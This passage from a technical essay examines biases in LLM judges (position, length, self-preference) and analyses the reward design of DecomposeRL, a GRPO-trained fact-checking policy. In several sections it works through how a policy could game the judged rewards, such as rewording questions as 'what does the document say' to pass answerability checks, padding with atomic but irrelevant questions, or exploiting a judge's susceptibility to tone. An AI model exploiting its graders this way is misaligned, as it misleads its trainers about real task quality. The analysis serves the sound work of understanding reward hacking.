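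There is a case for not worrying much about close pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ and sets the probability that text *i* beats text *j* at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

If the strengths of two texts differ by 0.1, the better one should win 52% of comparisons, so a wrong verdict is unsurprising and barely affects the ranking. If they differ by 3, it should win 95%, and a wrong verdict distorts the ranking much more. Brocai and Becker had six small models compare school texts and student essays. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, kept its verdict when the two texts were swapped in only 9% of the closest pairs of school texts and 46% of the most distant ones, yet its overall ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers'. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the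 quality of the ranking correlated strongly with consistency on distant pairs (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on close pairs (0.25).

This argument works well for ranking 200 essays, because each essay is compared many times and errors on close pairs average out. It is weaker for GRPO, where groups are small and normalization can magnify the judge's errors on nearly equal rollouts.

### Position bias

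A judge has a position bias if it tends to prefer the answer shown first, or the one shown second. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. When GPT-4 was inconsistent, it usually preferred the first answer. This part of the study most resembles comparing rollouts, because both answers came from one model.

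The bias depended on the subject and on how close the answers were in quality. In the MT-Bench paper's appendix, GPT-4 was consistent in 86% of cases on maths and coding, but in 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. When it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent in 99% of cases.

To counter position bias, Zheng and colleagues judged every pair in both orders and accepted only consistent wins. Randomizing the order also works with enough comparisons, because the bias averages out. They also tried adding three worked examples to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each judgment about four times as expensive and did not improve its agreement with people. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong or biased. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated a comparison, but chose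 one position over the other about 69% of the time.

Position bias has nearly disappeared in some recent judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict changed when they swapped the answers in 439 pairs, then subtracted how often it changed when they sent the same prompt again. After this subtraction, swapping changed at most 6% of verdicts for five models of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and at least 21% for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

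Other tests from the same autumn are less encouraging, though they used somewhat older judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when the judge had to pick a winner, swapping the order of two summaries reversed from 24% of verdicts (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). A model's position bias can also vary by task. Norman and colleagues found only a slight position bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries from SummEval, the same model chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and chose the second position in 794 of them.

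The order of the rollouts can't affect a pointwise judge like DecomposeRL's. This is an advantage over pairwise judging and partly makes up for the ties.

### Padding and self-preference

To test for a preference for long answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list in which every point appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version in 91.3% of cases (21 of 23), and GPT-4 did in 8.7% (2 of 23). The only remedy Zheng and colleagues proposed was, in effect, to use the stronger judge.

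Newer judges seem to have the opposite tendency. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, the verdicts of all five 2026 models shifted against it more often than chance would explain, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. Whether this counts as a bias is debatable, since padding does make an answer less clear.

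Recent models are no better than the older ones at ignoring an emotional tone or an invented citation. On pairs where both answers were correct but one was clearer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the clearer answer 97% of the time. When one of the answers was rewritten to add padding or emotion, that fell to 84%. A policy could learn to exploit this weakness.

The evidence on self-preference was inconclusive in 2023 and is still mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They had too little data to tell whether this was bias, so they proposed no remedy. This is hard to test because rewriting an answer in another model's style is likely to change its quality.

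Later researchers have found that much of the apparent self-preference has other causes. A model that rates its own answers highly may be right if it is the best model in the comparison. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats four well-known experiments and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty about the answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw scores of ten judges differed widely. Kimi K2.6 rated its own texts 1.09 points above other models' and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points below, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences.

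A judge can still appear biased in individual cases. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests from scientists, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models tested and also one of the three judges. It gave its closest rival, Claude Opus 5, a score 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did.

GRPO would cancel a bonus that a judge gave to every text from one model, but not the judge's preference for a style, because some rollouts have more of that style than others.

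### Maths and reference answers

GPT-4 was a poor judge of answers to maths questions, even ones it could solve itself. Zheng and colleagues had it compare answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 comparisons, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. In one example, it solved an elementary problem correctly when asked separately, but repeated the mistake in the answers it was judging.

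Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to 6 of 20. The answers being judged were still in its prompt, and it often copied their errors. Reference-guided grading reduced the failures to 3 of 20. In this method, GPT-4 first solved the problem without seeing the answers, then received its own solution as a reference for judging. The sample is tiny, but the explanation is plausible, and the method adds only one extra call per question.

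Good reference answers also help current judges by leaving less room for their own taste. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) has Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mark 1,540 answers to puzzles, with a reference solution for each. Each pair of judges agreed on at least 95% of the answers, and no judge favoured its own company's models by as much as one percentage point. With an earlier, more fragmentary set of references, Opus 4.8 had favoured Anthropic's models by 1.4 points.

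DecomposeRL's answerability judge has something similar, because it reads the document that should contain the answer. Its atomicity judge has no such aid, because whether a question asks about one thing or two is a matter of definition that a document can't settle.

### Harder tests of pairwise judging

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on pairs of answers in which one is objectively better. The researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept the questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), maths (56) and coding (42). Both answers in a pair come from the same model and have much the same style, so a judge can't succeed by recognizing the better model. That makes JudgeBench closer to GRPO than MT-Bench is, although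 its answers are much longer than DecomposeRL's questions.

Judges had to choose the correct answer in both orders, or choose it in one order and declare a tie in the other. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing.

Models have improved a lot since then. Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, turning reasoning off in the models that have it. The table shows six of these judges. The percentages exclude ties and are based on one verdict per pair, which is more lenient than JudgeBench's own procedure.

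| Judge | Released | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, agreement | JudgeBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 67% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec. 2024 | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Apr. 2025 | 0.41 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb. 2026 | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb. 2026 | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar. 2026 | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 look equally good on MT-Bench, but GPT-5.4's kappa is twice GPT-4o's on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A researcher who chose a judge by its agreement with MT-Bench's experts could therefore pick one that often can't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Norman and colleagues did not test Qwen3-32B, the judge in DecomposeRL, but their result for the smaller Qwen 3 8B is not encouraging.

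RewardBench 2 is harder in a different way. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, mostly give the judge one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The 1,865 prompts cover six areas:

- factual accuracy
- precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u"
- maths
- safety
- focus, meaning whether the answer stays on topic
- ties, where several answers are equally correct, such as colours of the rainbow

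Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best general-purpose model in 2025, with an average of 79.5%. Its weakest area was precise instructions, where it scored 61.9% and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. A short program can check these constraints, so a model that judges quality well may still fail to apply a simple rule.

Scores have since risen. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports 88.5% for Claude Opus with reasoning and 82.7% for GPT-5.6 without it, on a sample of 300 items. Its version of the benchmark appears to leave out the ties area. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result would be about 80% if it were calculated without ties and the other areas were weighted by their number of prompts.

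That paper is mainly about typed decision models, a newer and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On RewardBench 2, the best one, d1-ultra, scored 87.5%, about the same as Opus. On JudgeBench, four of these models scored 81% to 85% on pairs written by GPT-4o but only 74% to 78% on pairs written by Claude. A judge's accuracy therefore depends partly on which model wrote the answers, and a policy's answers change throughout training.

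Lukassen and colleagues found that a decision model typically costs 37 times less than an LLM judge of 2026, which would be useful in training, where the judge has to score every rollout. But all eight models they tested had a clear position bias. They also warn against using the models' probabilities as a reward without checking them. When they added an irrelevant cue, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer, the typical model's probability often moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. These shifts wouldn't show up in an evaluation that records only verdicts, but the policy would be trained on them if the reward were based on the probabilities.

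*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6. Jev came within three percentage points of GPT-6 where the verdict could be read directly from the text, but fell behind where the judge had to derive it, as in maths, code and logic. Atomicity and simple cases of answerability can probably be judged directly from the text. Coverage is closer to the tasks where Jev fell behind, because the judge has to derive a verdict from several answers.

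## DecomposeRL: turning judge answers into a reward

The policy in DecomposeRL is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. It receives a claim and a document, and writes the questions, the answers and the verdict itself. Its output, called a trace, starts with an analysis that breaks the claim into numbered sub-claims. The policy then asks one question, answers it from the document alone, notes which sub-claims are still open and asks the next question. If the document doesn't contain the answer, the policy should write "I don't know". After dealing with every sub-claim, it gives its verdict, either SUPPORTED or REFUTED.

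One test claim was that goalkeeper Marko Dmitrović plays in La Liga, the top Spanish football league. The trained policy generated two questions, who plays for SD Eibar and which league Eibar plays in, and combined the answers into the verdict SUPPORTED. The training set has 5,464 claims, roughly half of them false, from 14 fact-checking datasets.

### Seven rewards, three of them judged

Each trace receives the sum of seven rewards:

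| Reward | What earns it | Computed by |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Well-formed tags, an answer after every question and a valid verdict | Rule |
| Question count | A number of questions close to a target | Rule |
| Diversity | Questions that differ from each other | Embedding model |
| Verification | A verdict that matches the true label | Rule |
| Coverage | Answers from which a judge can recover the true verdict | Qwen3-32B judge |
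| Necessity | Answers that each make a difference to that verdict | Qwen3-32B judge |
| Joint quality | Atomic, answerable questions with correct answers | Qwen3-32B judge |

The target question count for each claim is the number of questions GPT-5-mini wrote for it before training began. The reward is highest at the target and falls linearly on either side. To encourage diversity, an embedding model maps questions with similar meanings to similar vectors, and the reward penalizes questions whose vectors are close together.

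The paper gives the number of judged rewards as five, while the table has three, because the table counts joint quality as one reward. Joint quality combines three judgments (answerability, atomicity and answer correctness), and the other two judged signals are coverage and necessity. For the same reason, the project page by Roy Dipta and colleagues lists nine signals under the heading "7 Rewards".

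A trace with three questions needs 13 judgments: three for each question, one for coverage and three for necessity. The judge runs at temperature 0, and the training software stores its replies, so identical prompts always get the same score. This removes random noise from the reward, but it also means a mistake never averages out, because the policy gets the same wrong score whenever it repeats the same question about the same claim.

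### Judging one question at a time

For answerability, the judge sees the document and the question but not the policy's answer. It returns 1 if the document states the answer or the answer follows directly from stated facts. It returns 0 if the text isn't a question, the document lacks a necessary detail, or answering would take outside knowledge. It also returns 0 if the question is only partly answerable or the judge is unsure. As a result, the judge probably rejects good questions more often than it accepts bad ones, which encourages the policy to ask for facts that are easy to look up.

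A policy could easily get around this check by asking what the document contains. "Where does the vervet monkey live?" can't be answered from a document about the Tantalus monkey, but "Does the document mention where the vervet monkey lives?" can, because the answer is no. Such questions are sometimes reasonable, since a fact-checker needs to know when the evidence doesn't cover something, but the same wording could make almost any question answerable. The model card, Hugging Face's *decomposeRL 7b*, includes a sample trace about a political claim, and both of its questions begin "What does the evidence document say about".

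For atomicity, the judge sees the claim and the question, and answers yes or no to five checks:

1. Is the text a question?
2. Does it ask about exactly one thing?
3. Does it avoid joining separate things with "and", "or" or similar words?
4. Is it verifiable, meaning that it doesn't call for an opinion or an essay?
5. Does it refer to a specific entity, fact, number or detail in the claim?

The score is the share of checks that the question passes:

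$$R_{\text{atom}}^{(i)} = \frac{\text{number of yes answers for question } i}{5}$$

Only the second and third checks test atomicity as defined earlier. The other three test whether the question is a proper, specific question, and a competent model will pass them nearly every time. A compound question will therefore usually score at least 0.6. The second and third checks also overlap, so a compound question that contains "and" loses 0.4, while one that adds its second fact in brackets loses 0.2.

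Roy Dipta and colleagues chose this checklist over a rating from 0 to 10. A rating leaves the judge to decide what separates a 6 from a 7, and the scale affects the result. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings on several scales across six benchmarks and found that they agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5. The checklist also has six possible scores, but a researcher can look up the reason for each lost point. When Lee and colleagues replaced ratings of summaries with checklists, different judge models agreed with each other much more often.

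The last of the three judgments is answer correctness. The judge receives the document and the answer, and returns 1 if the answer is consistent with the document and adds no outside facts. One test trace involved the claim that three of the five highest-earning golfers on the 2001 PGA Tour were American. The document listed four Americans, but the policy counted three and labeled the claim SUPPORTED. Roy Dipta and colleagues attribute this to a lack of consistency between answers, since another answer in the trace named all five golfers, and none of the seven rewards directly penalizes such inconsistency. In training, however, a judge that counted correctly would have given the wrong answer a 0, and the policy would also have lost the verification reward.

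### Why the three scores are multiplied

The joint quality reward multiplies the three scores for each question and averages the products over the $n$ questions:

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{ans}}^{(i)} \times R_{\text{atom}}^{(i)} \times R_{\text{corr}}^{(i)}$$

Suppose the policy writes this trace for the claim that the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* won the Nobel Prize in Literature:

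1. Who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and who wrote *Animal Farm*? (George Orwell wrote both.)
2. Did the Nobel committee ever shortlist Orwell? (I don't know.)
3. Did the author win the Nobel Prize in Literature? (No, the document states that Orwell never received a Nobel Prize.)

A judge that applied the instructions correctly would give these scores:

| Question | Answerability | Atomicity | Correctness | Product |
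|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (compound) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 (unanswerable) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward is the average of the products, (0.6 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.53. If DecomposeRL averaged the three scores for each question instead of multiplying them, the unanswerable question would get 0.67 for being atomic and having an honest answer, and the whole trace would get 0.84.

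The product also changes how much an improvement raises the reward. Making question 2 more specific or rewording its answer doesn't raise the reward while the question stays unanswerable. Dropping question 2 raises the reward from 0.53 to 0.80. Keeping it and splitting question 1 into two atomic questions instead raises the reward from 0.53 to 0.75.

A question must pass the answerability and correctness judgments to get a nonzero product, because each is scored either 0 or 1, but it can get partial credit for atomicity. If it fails only one of the five atomicity checks, the product is 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The earlier sample question about *Get Low*, with its second fact in brackets, would probably be such a case. Atomicity alone brings the product to zero only if a question fails all five checks, including the one for being a question. Hugging Face's model card is therefore only partly right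 that a question has to pass all three judgments at once "rather than scoring partial credit". The same applies to the paper's description of the product as requiring success on several criteria simultaneously.

The penalty for compound questions is therefore mild. In a trace with three questions, one failed check lowers the joint reward by 0.067, while the coverage reward is worth a full point. If combining two questions made the trace even slightly more likely to reach the right verdict, the policy could earn more reward overall by combining them.

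The formula also gives no credit for answering that something is unknown. In one test trace, the claim was that the Tantalus monkey and the vervet monkey both live in Ethiopia and West Africa, and the document covered only the Tantalus. The policy generated a question about the vervet, answered that this was unknown, and refuted the claim because Ethiopia was not in the Tantalus monkey's range. Roy Dipta and colleagues present this as the behaviour the joint reward is meant to produce. But an unanswerable question has a product of zero whatever the answer is, so an invented range would have scored the same. Coverage and verification can discourage an invented answer only when such an answer leads to the wrong verdict.

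### Coverage: recovering the verdict from the answers

A policy can reach the right verdict after asking irrelevant questions, especially when there are only two verdicts to choose from. The verification reward can't detect this because it looks only at the verdict. For coverage, the judge sees the claim and the list of answers, without the document or the questions, and decides between SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NOT ENOUGH INFORMATION. The reward compares this verdict, $\hat{\ell}$, with the true label, $\ell^*$:

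$$R_{\text{cov}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{\ell}(\text{claim}, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \ell^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

True labels are always SUPPORTED or REFUTED, so NOT ENOUGH INFORMATION earns nothing. Because the judge doesn't see the questions, each answer has to make sense by itself. A bare "No" to the question about the prize would be useless, while "No, Orwell never received a Nobel Prize" is enough.

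The judge may return SUPPORTED only if the answers confirm every part of the claim, but a single contradicting answer is enough for REFUTED. A full coverage score is therefore good evidence that the policy checked every part of a true claim, but for a false claim it may mean only that the policy found one error. In the worked trace above, the third answer alone is enough for the full coverage reward, whether or not the policy asked who wrote the books.

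This logic is sound for reaching a verdict, because a claim with one false part is false. It is less useful to a reader who wants to know everything wrong with the claim. The prompt instructs the policy to address every sub-claim, but for the false claims that make up half the training set, the policy gets the same coverage reward if it stops at the first contradiction.

A judge can also recover the verdict without a proper decomposition. The sample trace on the model card concerns the claim that Kevin Nicholson earned over $1 million advising companies that closed Wisconsin plants and laid off 1,900 people. One of its two questions is what the document says about "the companies and layoffs", which covers several parts of the claim. The answer repeats most of the relevant passage, including a fact-checker's rating of "Mostly False". A coverage judge can use that rating to reach the verdict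 with little help from the other facts.

The judge can also draw on facts from its training. Its prompt calls for a verdict based on the answers but, unlike the answerability prompt, doesn't explicitly rule out outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B probably learned in training that Orwell wrote both novels, and may use that fact to fill such a gap. Coverage scores are therefore probably more trustworthy for obscure claims than for famous ones.

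### Necessity: removing one answer at a time

Coverage can't detect superfluous questions, because adding an irrelevant answer normally leaves the verdict unchanged. Since the judge's direct relevance ratings had hardly varied, Roy Dipta and colleagues replaced them with a leave-one-out test, in which the judge repeats the coverage task with one answer missing. The result falls into one of four states:

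| Verdict from all answers | Verdict without answer *i* | State of answer *i* |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Necessary |
| Right | Right | Redundant |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neutral |
| Wrong | Right | Harmful |

Each state has its own score, and the trace receives the lowest score of any of its answers:

$$R_{\text{nec}} = \min_{i} \, s(\text{state of answer } i)$$

The judge never has to rate how useful an answer is, which is an advantage over a relevance rating. It does the same task twice, and comparing the results shows how useful the answer is. The comparison can also show that an answer is harmful, which a relevance rating would probably miss because a misleading answer can still be on topic.

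The test works well for the claim about Dmitrović. Without the answer about his club or the one about the club's league, the remaining answer can't confirm that he plays in La Liga. Both answers are necessary, so the trace gets the top score. (If Qwen3-32B happens to remember that Eibar played in La Liga, it may wrongly classify the second answer as redundant.)

The necessity reward handles false claims less well. In the worked trace about Orwell, removing the third answer leaves the judge with too little information, so that answer is necessary. The other two are redundant, because the third answer still refutes the claim when either is removed. The minimum is therefore the score for a redundant answer. The same applies to the three questions that the trained system actually asked about this claim. Its questions about who wrote the books are sensible, but the necessity reward scores them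 the same as padding.

A trace with two independent contradictions may contain no necessary answer, because either contradiction is enough to refute the claim. For a false claim, the surest way to get a top necessity score is to ask only the question that exposes the error. The question-count reward discourages this if GPT-5-mini wrote more than one question for the claim.

Taking the minimum also weakens the penalty for padding, because once a trace contains one redundant answer, further redundant answers don't lower its necessity score. Suppose the policy adds "In what year did *Animal Farm* appear?" to the worked trace. The question is atomic and answerable, so the joint reward rises from 0.53 to 0.65, while coverage and necessity stay the same. Only the question-count reward, and possibly diversity, could offset this increase. Averaging over the answers would still penalize padding, but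 it would also let several necessary answers make up for a harmful one.

### What happens when the seven rewards are added

Multiplication prevents compensation within a question, but DecomposeRL then adds the joint reward to the other six, so a high score on one reward can still compensate for a low score on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this kind of compensation in medical advice. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, rewarding each answer with a weighted sum of the checklist criteria it met. The model's score on checklists of this type rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

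A test without training suggests why. Adding the name of a specific item to an answer, without any analysis, raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met all of them, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3. Training with the grouped criteria recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. These results support multiplying answerability, atomicity and correctness in DecomposeRL, though its graded atomicity score makes the product more lenient than an all-or-nothing group.

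The groups in that experiment could still compensate for each other, as DecomposeRL's seven rewards can. A trace about Orwell's publication dates would lose one point for failing on coverage. If its questions and answers were flawless, it would gain 0.47 on joint quality compared with the worked trace, which doesn't make up for the loss, and the necessity reward may widen the gap. Coverage therefore outweighs flawless but irrelevant questions in this case. When coverage differs less across a group, joint quality and the rule-based rewards matter more.

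Adding the rewards before normalization also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. GRPO calculates the same advantages when the totals are 0 and 1 as when they are 0 and 2, although the better rollout earns one reward in the first case and both in the second. Their method normalizes each reward separately before adding them, and in their experiments it trained models better on tool use, maths and coding.

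They also found that a model may concentrate on an easy reward even when a harder one has a larger weight. One remedy is to give the easy reward only when the hard one passes a threshold. In DecomposeRL, this could mean rewarding atomic questions only if the answers recover the verdict. That rule would remove the incentive for atomic, irrelevant questions, but it would give the policy less guidance on claims it can't yet solve.

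### Training on claims without labels

True labels are expensive, so Roy Dipta and colleagues also designed a version of DecomposeRL that uses them for only some of the training claims. On unlabelled claims, this version drops verification and replaces coverage and necessity, because all three need a label. Format, question count, diversity and joint quality stay the same.

The substitute for coverage is a vote. The policy has already written eight traces for the claim, each with a verdict, and the most common verdict $\hat{\ell}^*$ serves as the label. A trace $j$ gets 1 if its own verdict agrees:

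$$R_{\text{cov}}^{(j)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{\ell}_j = \hat{\ell}^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Despite its name, this reward is closer to a verification reward, with the majority verdict as a guessed label, than to a measure of coverage. The judge no longer reads the answers, and a trace with irrelevant questions gets the full reward if its verdict matches the majority.

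The guess can be wrong. Suppose a claim is false, but five of the eight traces call it SUPPORTED. If this were the only reward, GRPO would give the five wrong traces an advantage of 0.77 and the three correct ones −1.29, which would make the policy more likely to repeat the mistake.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that GRPO amplifies such errors when the winning answer has few votes, because those few traces then get a large positive advantage. With only two verdicts, the winner always has at least half the votes, which limits that effect. The larger risk here is that correct traces in the minority get a large negative advantage. If seven traces are wrong and one is right, each wrong trace gets an advantage of 0.38 and the correct one gets −2.65.

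More traces don't necessarily help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this case of two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and distinguish two kinds of error. The sampled majority may differ by chance from the answer the policy usually gives, which becomes rarer as the number of traces grows. Or the policy's usual answer may be wrong, and then more traces make the vote more likely to produce the wrong label. If each trace has a 40% chance of being right, a vote among seven is wrong about 71% of the time, and a vote among 63 about 95%. Without labels, there is generally no way to tell whether a confident majority is right.

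Training can then reinforce the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which a wrong majority answer earns the reward, gets more votes in the next round and becomes harder to overturn. It also reports that wrong majorities were much more common on difficult questions.

Roy Dipta and colleagues argue that the majority vote usually matches the true label when the document is sufficient to verify the claim. That is plausible for ordinary claims, but they kept only claims on which an existing fact-checking model had a confidence between 0.3 and 0.8, partly to remove those too easy for the policy to learn from. This filter removes many of the claims on which a majority vote would be most reliable.

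A good counterargument is that wrong labels matter less than they seem to. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the training updates from majority votes with those from true labels on maths problems. Averaged over many problems, the two pointed in the same direction for all five models tested. The wrong labels pushed the model in different directions and largely cancelled out, while the correct labels pushed in a shared direction.

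Random errors mainly shrink the update. If 30% of labels are flipped independently, the wrong 30% cancel part of the correct 70%, so the expected update keeps its direction but is 40% of its normal size. When Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share of labels by a rule that favoured certain kinds of response across all problems, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. Errors are therefore more harmful when the policy makes the same kind of mistake on many claims.

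That is a real possibility in claim verification. For example, a policy might tend to choose SUPPORTED whenever a claim shares many words with the document, and its errors would then all push in one direction. DecomposeRL's batches are also much smaller than those in the maths experiments, where the shared signal became dominant at around 40 to 50 problems and the main training runs used 256 at a time. DecomposeRL makes 5,464 updates in two passes over 5,464 claims, so each update covers only two claims. Errors can still cancel over successive updates, but they cancel little within each one. The labelled claims in the mix also provide some correction, if there are enough of them.

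The substitute for necessity has a different flaw. It scores an answer 1 if removing that answer changes the judge's verdict and 0 if it doesn't. Roy Dipta and colleagues note that this still measures whether an answer contributes to the verdict. But without a true label, the reward is the same whether removing the answer makes a right verdict wrong or a wrong verdict right. Suppose the policy invents a Nobel Prize for Orwell, and this answer alone makes the judge return SUPPORTED. The labeled version would give this harmful answer the worst score, but the substitute gives it 1, the same as a necessary answer.

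According to the model card, necessity is the only one of the seven signals that can train the policy to remove misleading questions. Necessity cannot do this on unlabelled claims, where the main protection against an invented fact is the judge's check of each answer against the document.

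## DecomposeRL: what the judged rewards added and what they cost

Roy Dipta and colleagues tested the trained policy on nine "in-domain" sets of claims, which share a source with the training claims, and two "out-of-domain" sets. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of true claims the system labels SUPPORTED and the percentage of false claims it labels REFUTED. A system that always answers SUPPORTED scores 50, whatever proportion of the claims is true.

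### Accuracy on the benchmarks

The two out-of-domain benchmarks are CoverBench, whose claims require several steps of reasoning over long documents and tables, and LLM-AggreFact, which collects factual checks of text written by language models.

| System | In-domain average | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact | Out-of-domain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B model, verdict only | 83.7 | 52.5 | 74.9 | 63.7 |
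| Untrained 7B model, reasoning first | 83.3 | 59.7 | 77.2 | 68.5 |
| Decomposed Prompting, 7B | 81.9 | 55.3 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| HiSS, 7B | 81.1 | 58.3 | 75.7 | 67.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 80.5 | 54.6 | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| **DecomposeRL, 7B** | 86.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 | 69.8 |
| Decomposed Prompting, 32B | 86.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71.8 |
| Self-Ask, GPT-4.1-mini | 86.8 | 68.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 |

DecomposeRL starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before training, that model's best averages were 83.7 and 68.5, each from a different prompt, and training improved on them by 2.6 and 1.3 points. Compared with the verdict-only prompt, the largest in-domain gains were on HoVer (5.4 points) and Ex-FEVER (4.9). Claims in both datasets combine several facts, so one would expect decomposition to help there.

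Decomposed Prompting, HiSS and Self-Ask use prompting alone to make a model split up a claim or question. Roy Dipta and colleagues ran eight earlier decomposition methods on the 7B model, and all eight did worse in-domain than asking the model directly for a verdict. DecomposeRL beat the best of the eight by 4.4 points in-domain and 2.8 out-of-domain. This is probably its most useful result, since readers get a trace to inspect without giving up accuracy.

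The claim in the paper's abstract that the 7B policy matches 32B baselines and GPT-4.1-mini holds only in-domain, where the gaps are 0.2 and 0.5 points. Out-of-domain, the policy trails them by 2.0 and 4.0 points. Results were similar for a 3B model trained with the same rewards. Its in-domain average rose from 79.2 to 83.9, about the level of the untrained 7B model, but its out-of-domain average rose only from 62.7 to 63.2.

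LLM-AggreFact is also a doubtful test of generalization. Roy Dipta and colleagues write that neither out-of-domain corpus contributed to training, but their breakdown of the training set lists 1,069 claims from LLM-AggreFact, more than from any other source. The earlier example about Lil Jon's *Get Low* is one of them. The researchers removed training claims that closely resembled test claims, so the policy probably never saw the test items, but it was trained on other claims from the same corpus. The policy still scored slightly below the untrained model with reasoning on LLM-AggreFact, so the whole out-of-domain gain of 1.3 points comes from CoverBench.

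None of these comparisons isolates the judge's contribution, because the paper has no run of the same training with only the format and verification rewards, which need no judge. Reinforcement learning on verdict correctness alone might account for much of the 2.6 points.

### Training with fewer labels

The policy averaged 84.6 in-domain and 69.7 out-of-domain when trained with true labels for only 10% of the claims (about 550 of 5,464) and the substitutes described earlier for the rest. Both figures are still above the untrained model's best. At least by these averages, the 10% gave most of the benefit of the full set of labels.

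However, the experiment used more labels than that to choose its training claims. It filtered claims for difficulty by how confident MiniCheck-7B, an existing fact-checking model, was in the *true* label, and later balanced true and false claims. Both steps need a label for every claim. In a field with labels for only a tenth of its claims, a researcher would have to select the rest some other way, and the results might be worse.

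Roy Dipta and colleagues also trained the policy at three rates in between:

| Claims with labels | In-domain average | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.6 | 60.6 | 78.7 |
| 30% | 86.0 | 58.1 | 75.8 |
| 50% | 84.9 | 54.3 | 75.7 |
| 70% | 86.2 | 54.4 | 76.3 |
| 100% | 86.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 |

The in-domain average hardly changes, but the CoverBench score varies by 8.2 points, and more labels don't consistently help. With 50% and 70% of the labels, the trained policy does worse on CoverBench than the untrained model with reasoning.

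The paper's explanation is that CoverBench depends on long documents, and claims with long documents, which were added specially, make up only 8.5% of the training set. At the middle rates, these claims are split between label-based rewards and the substitutes, so neither kind of reward has enough examples to teach the policy much. At 10%, almost none of these claims have labels, and the policy relies on the original model's ability to handle long texts.

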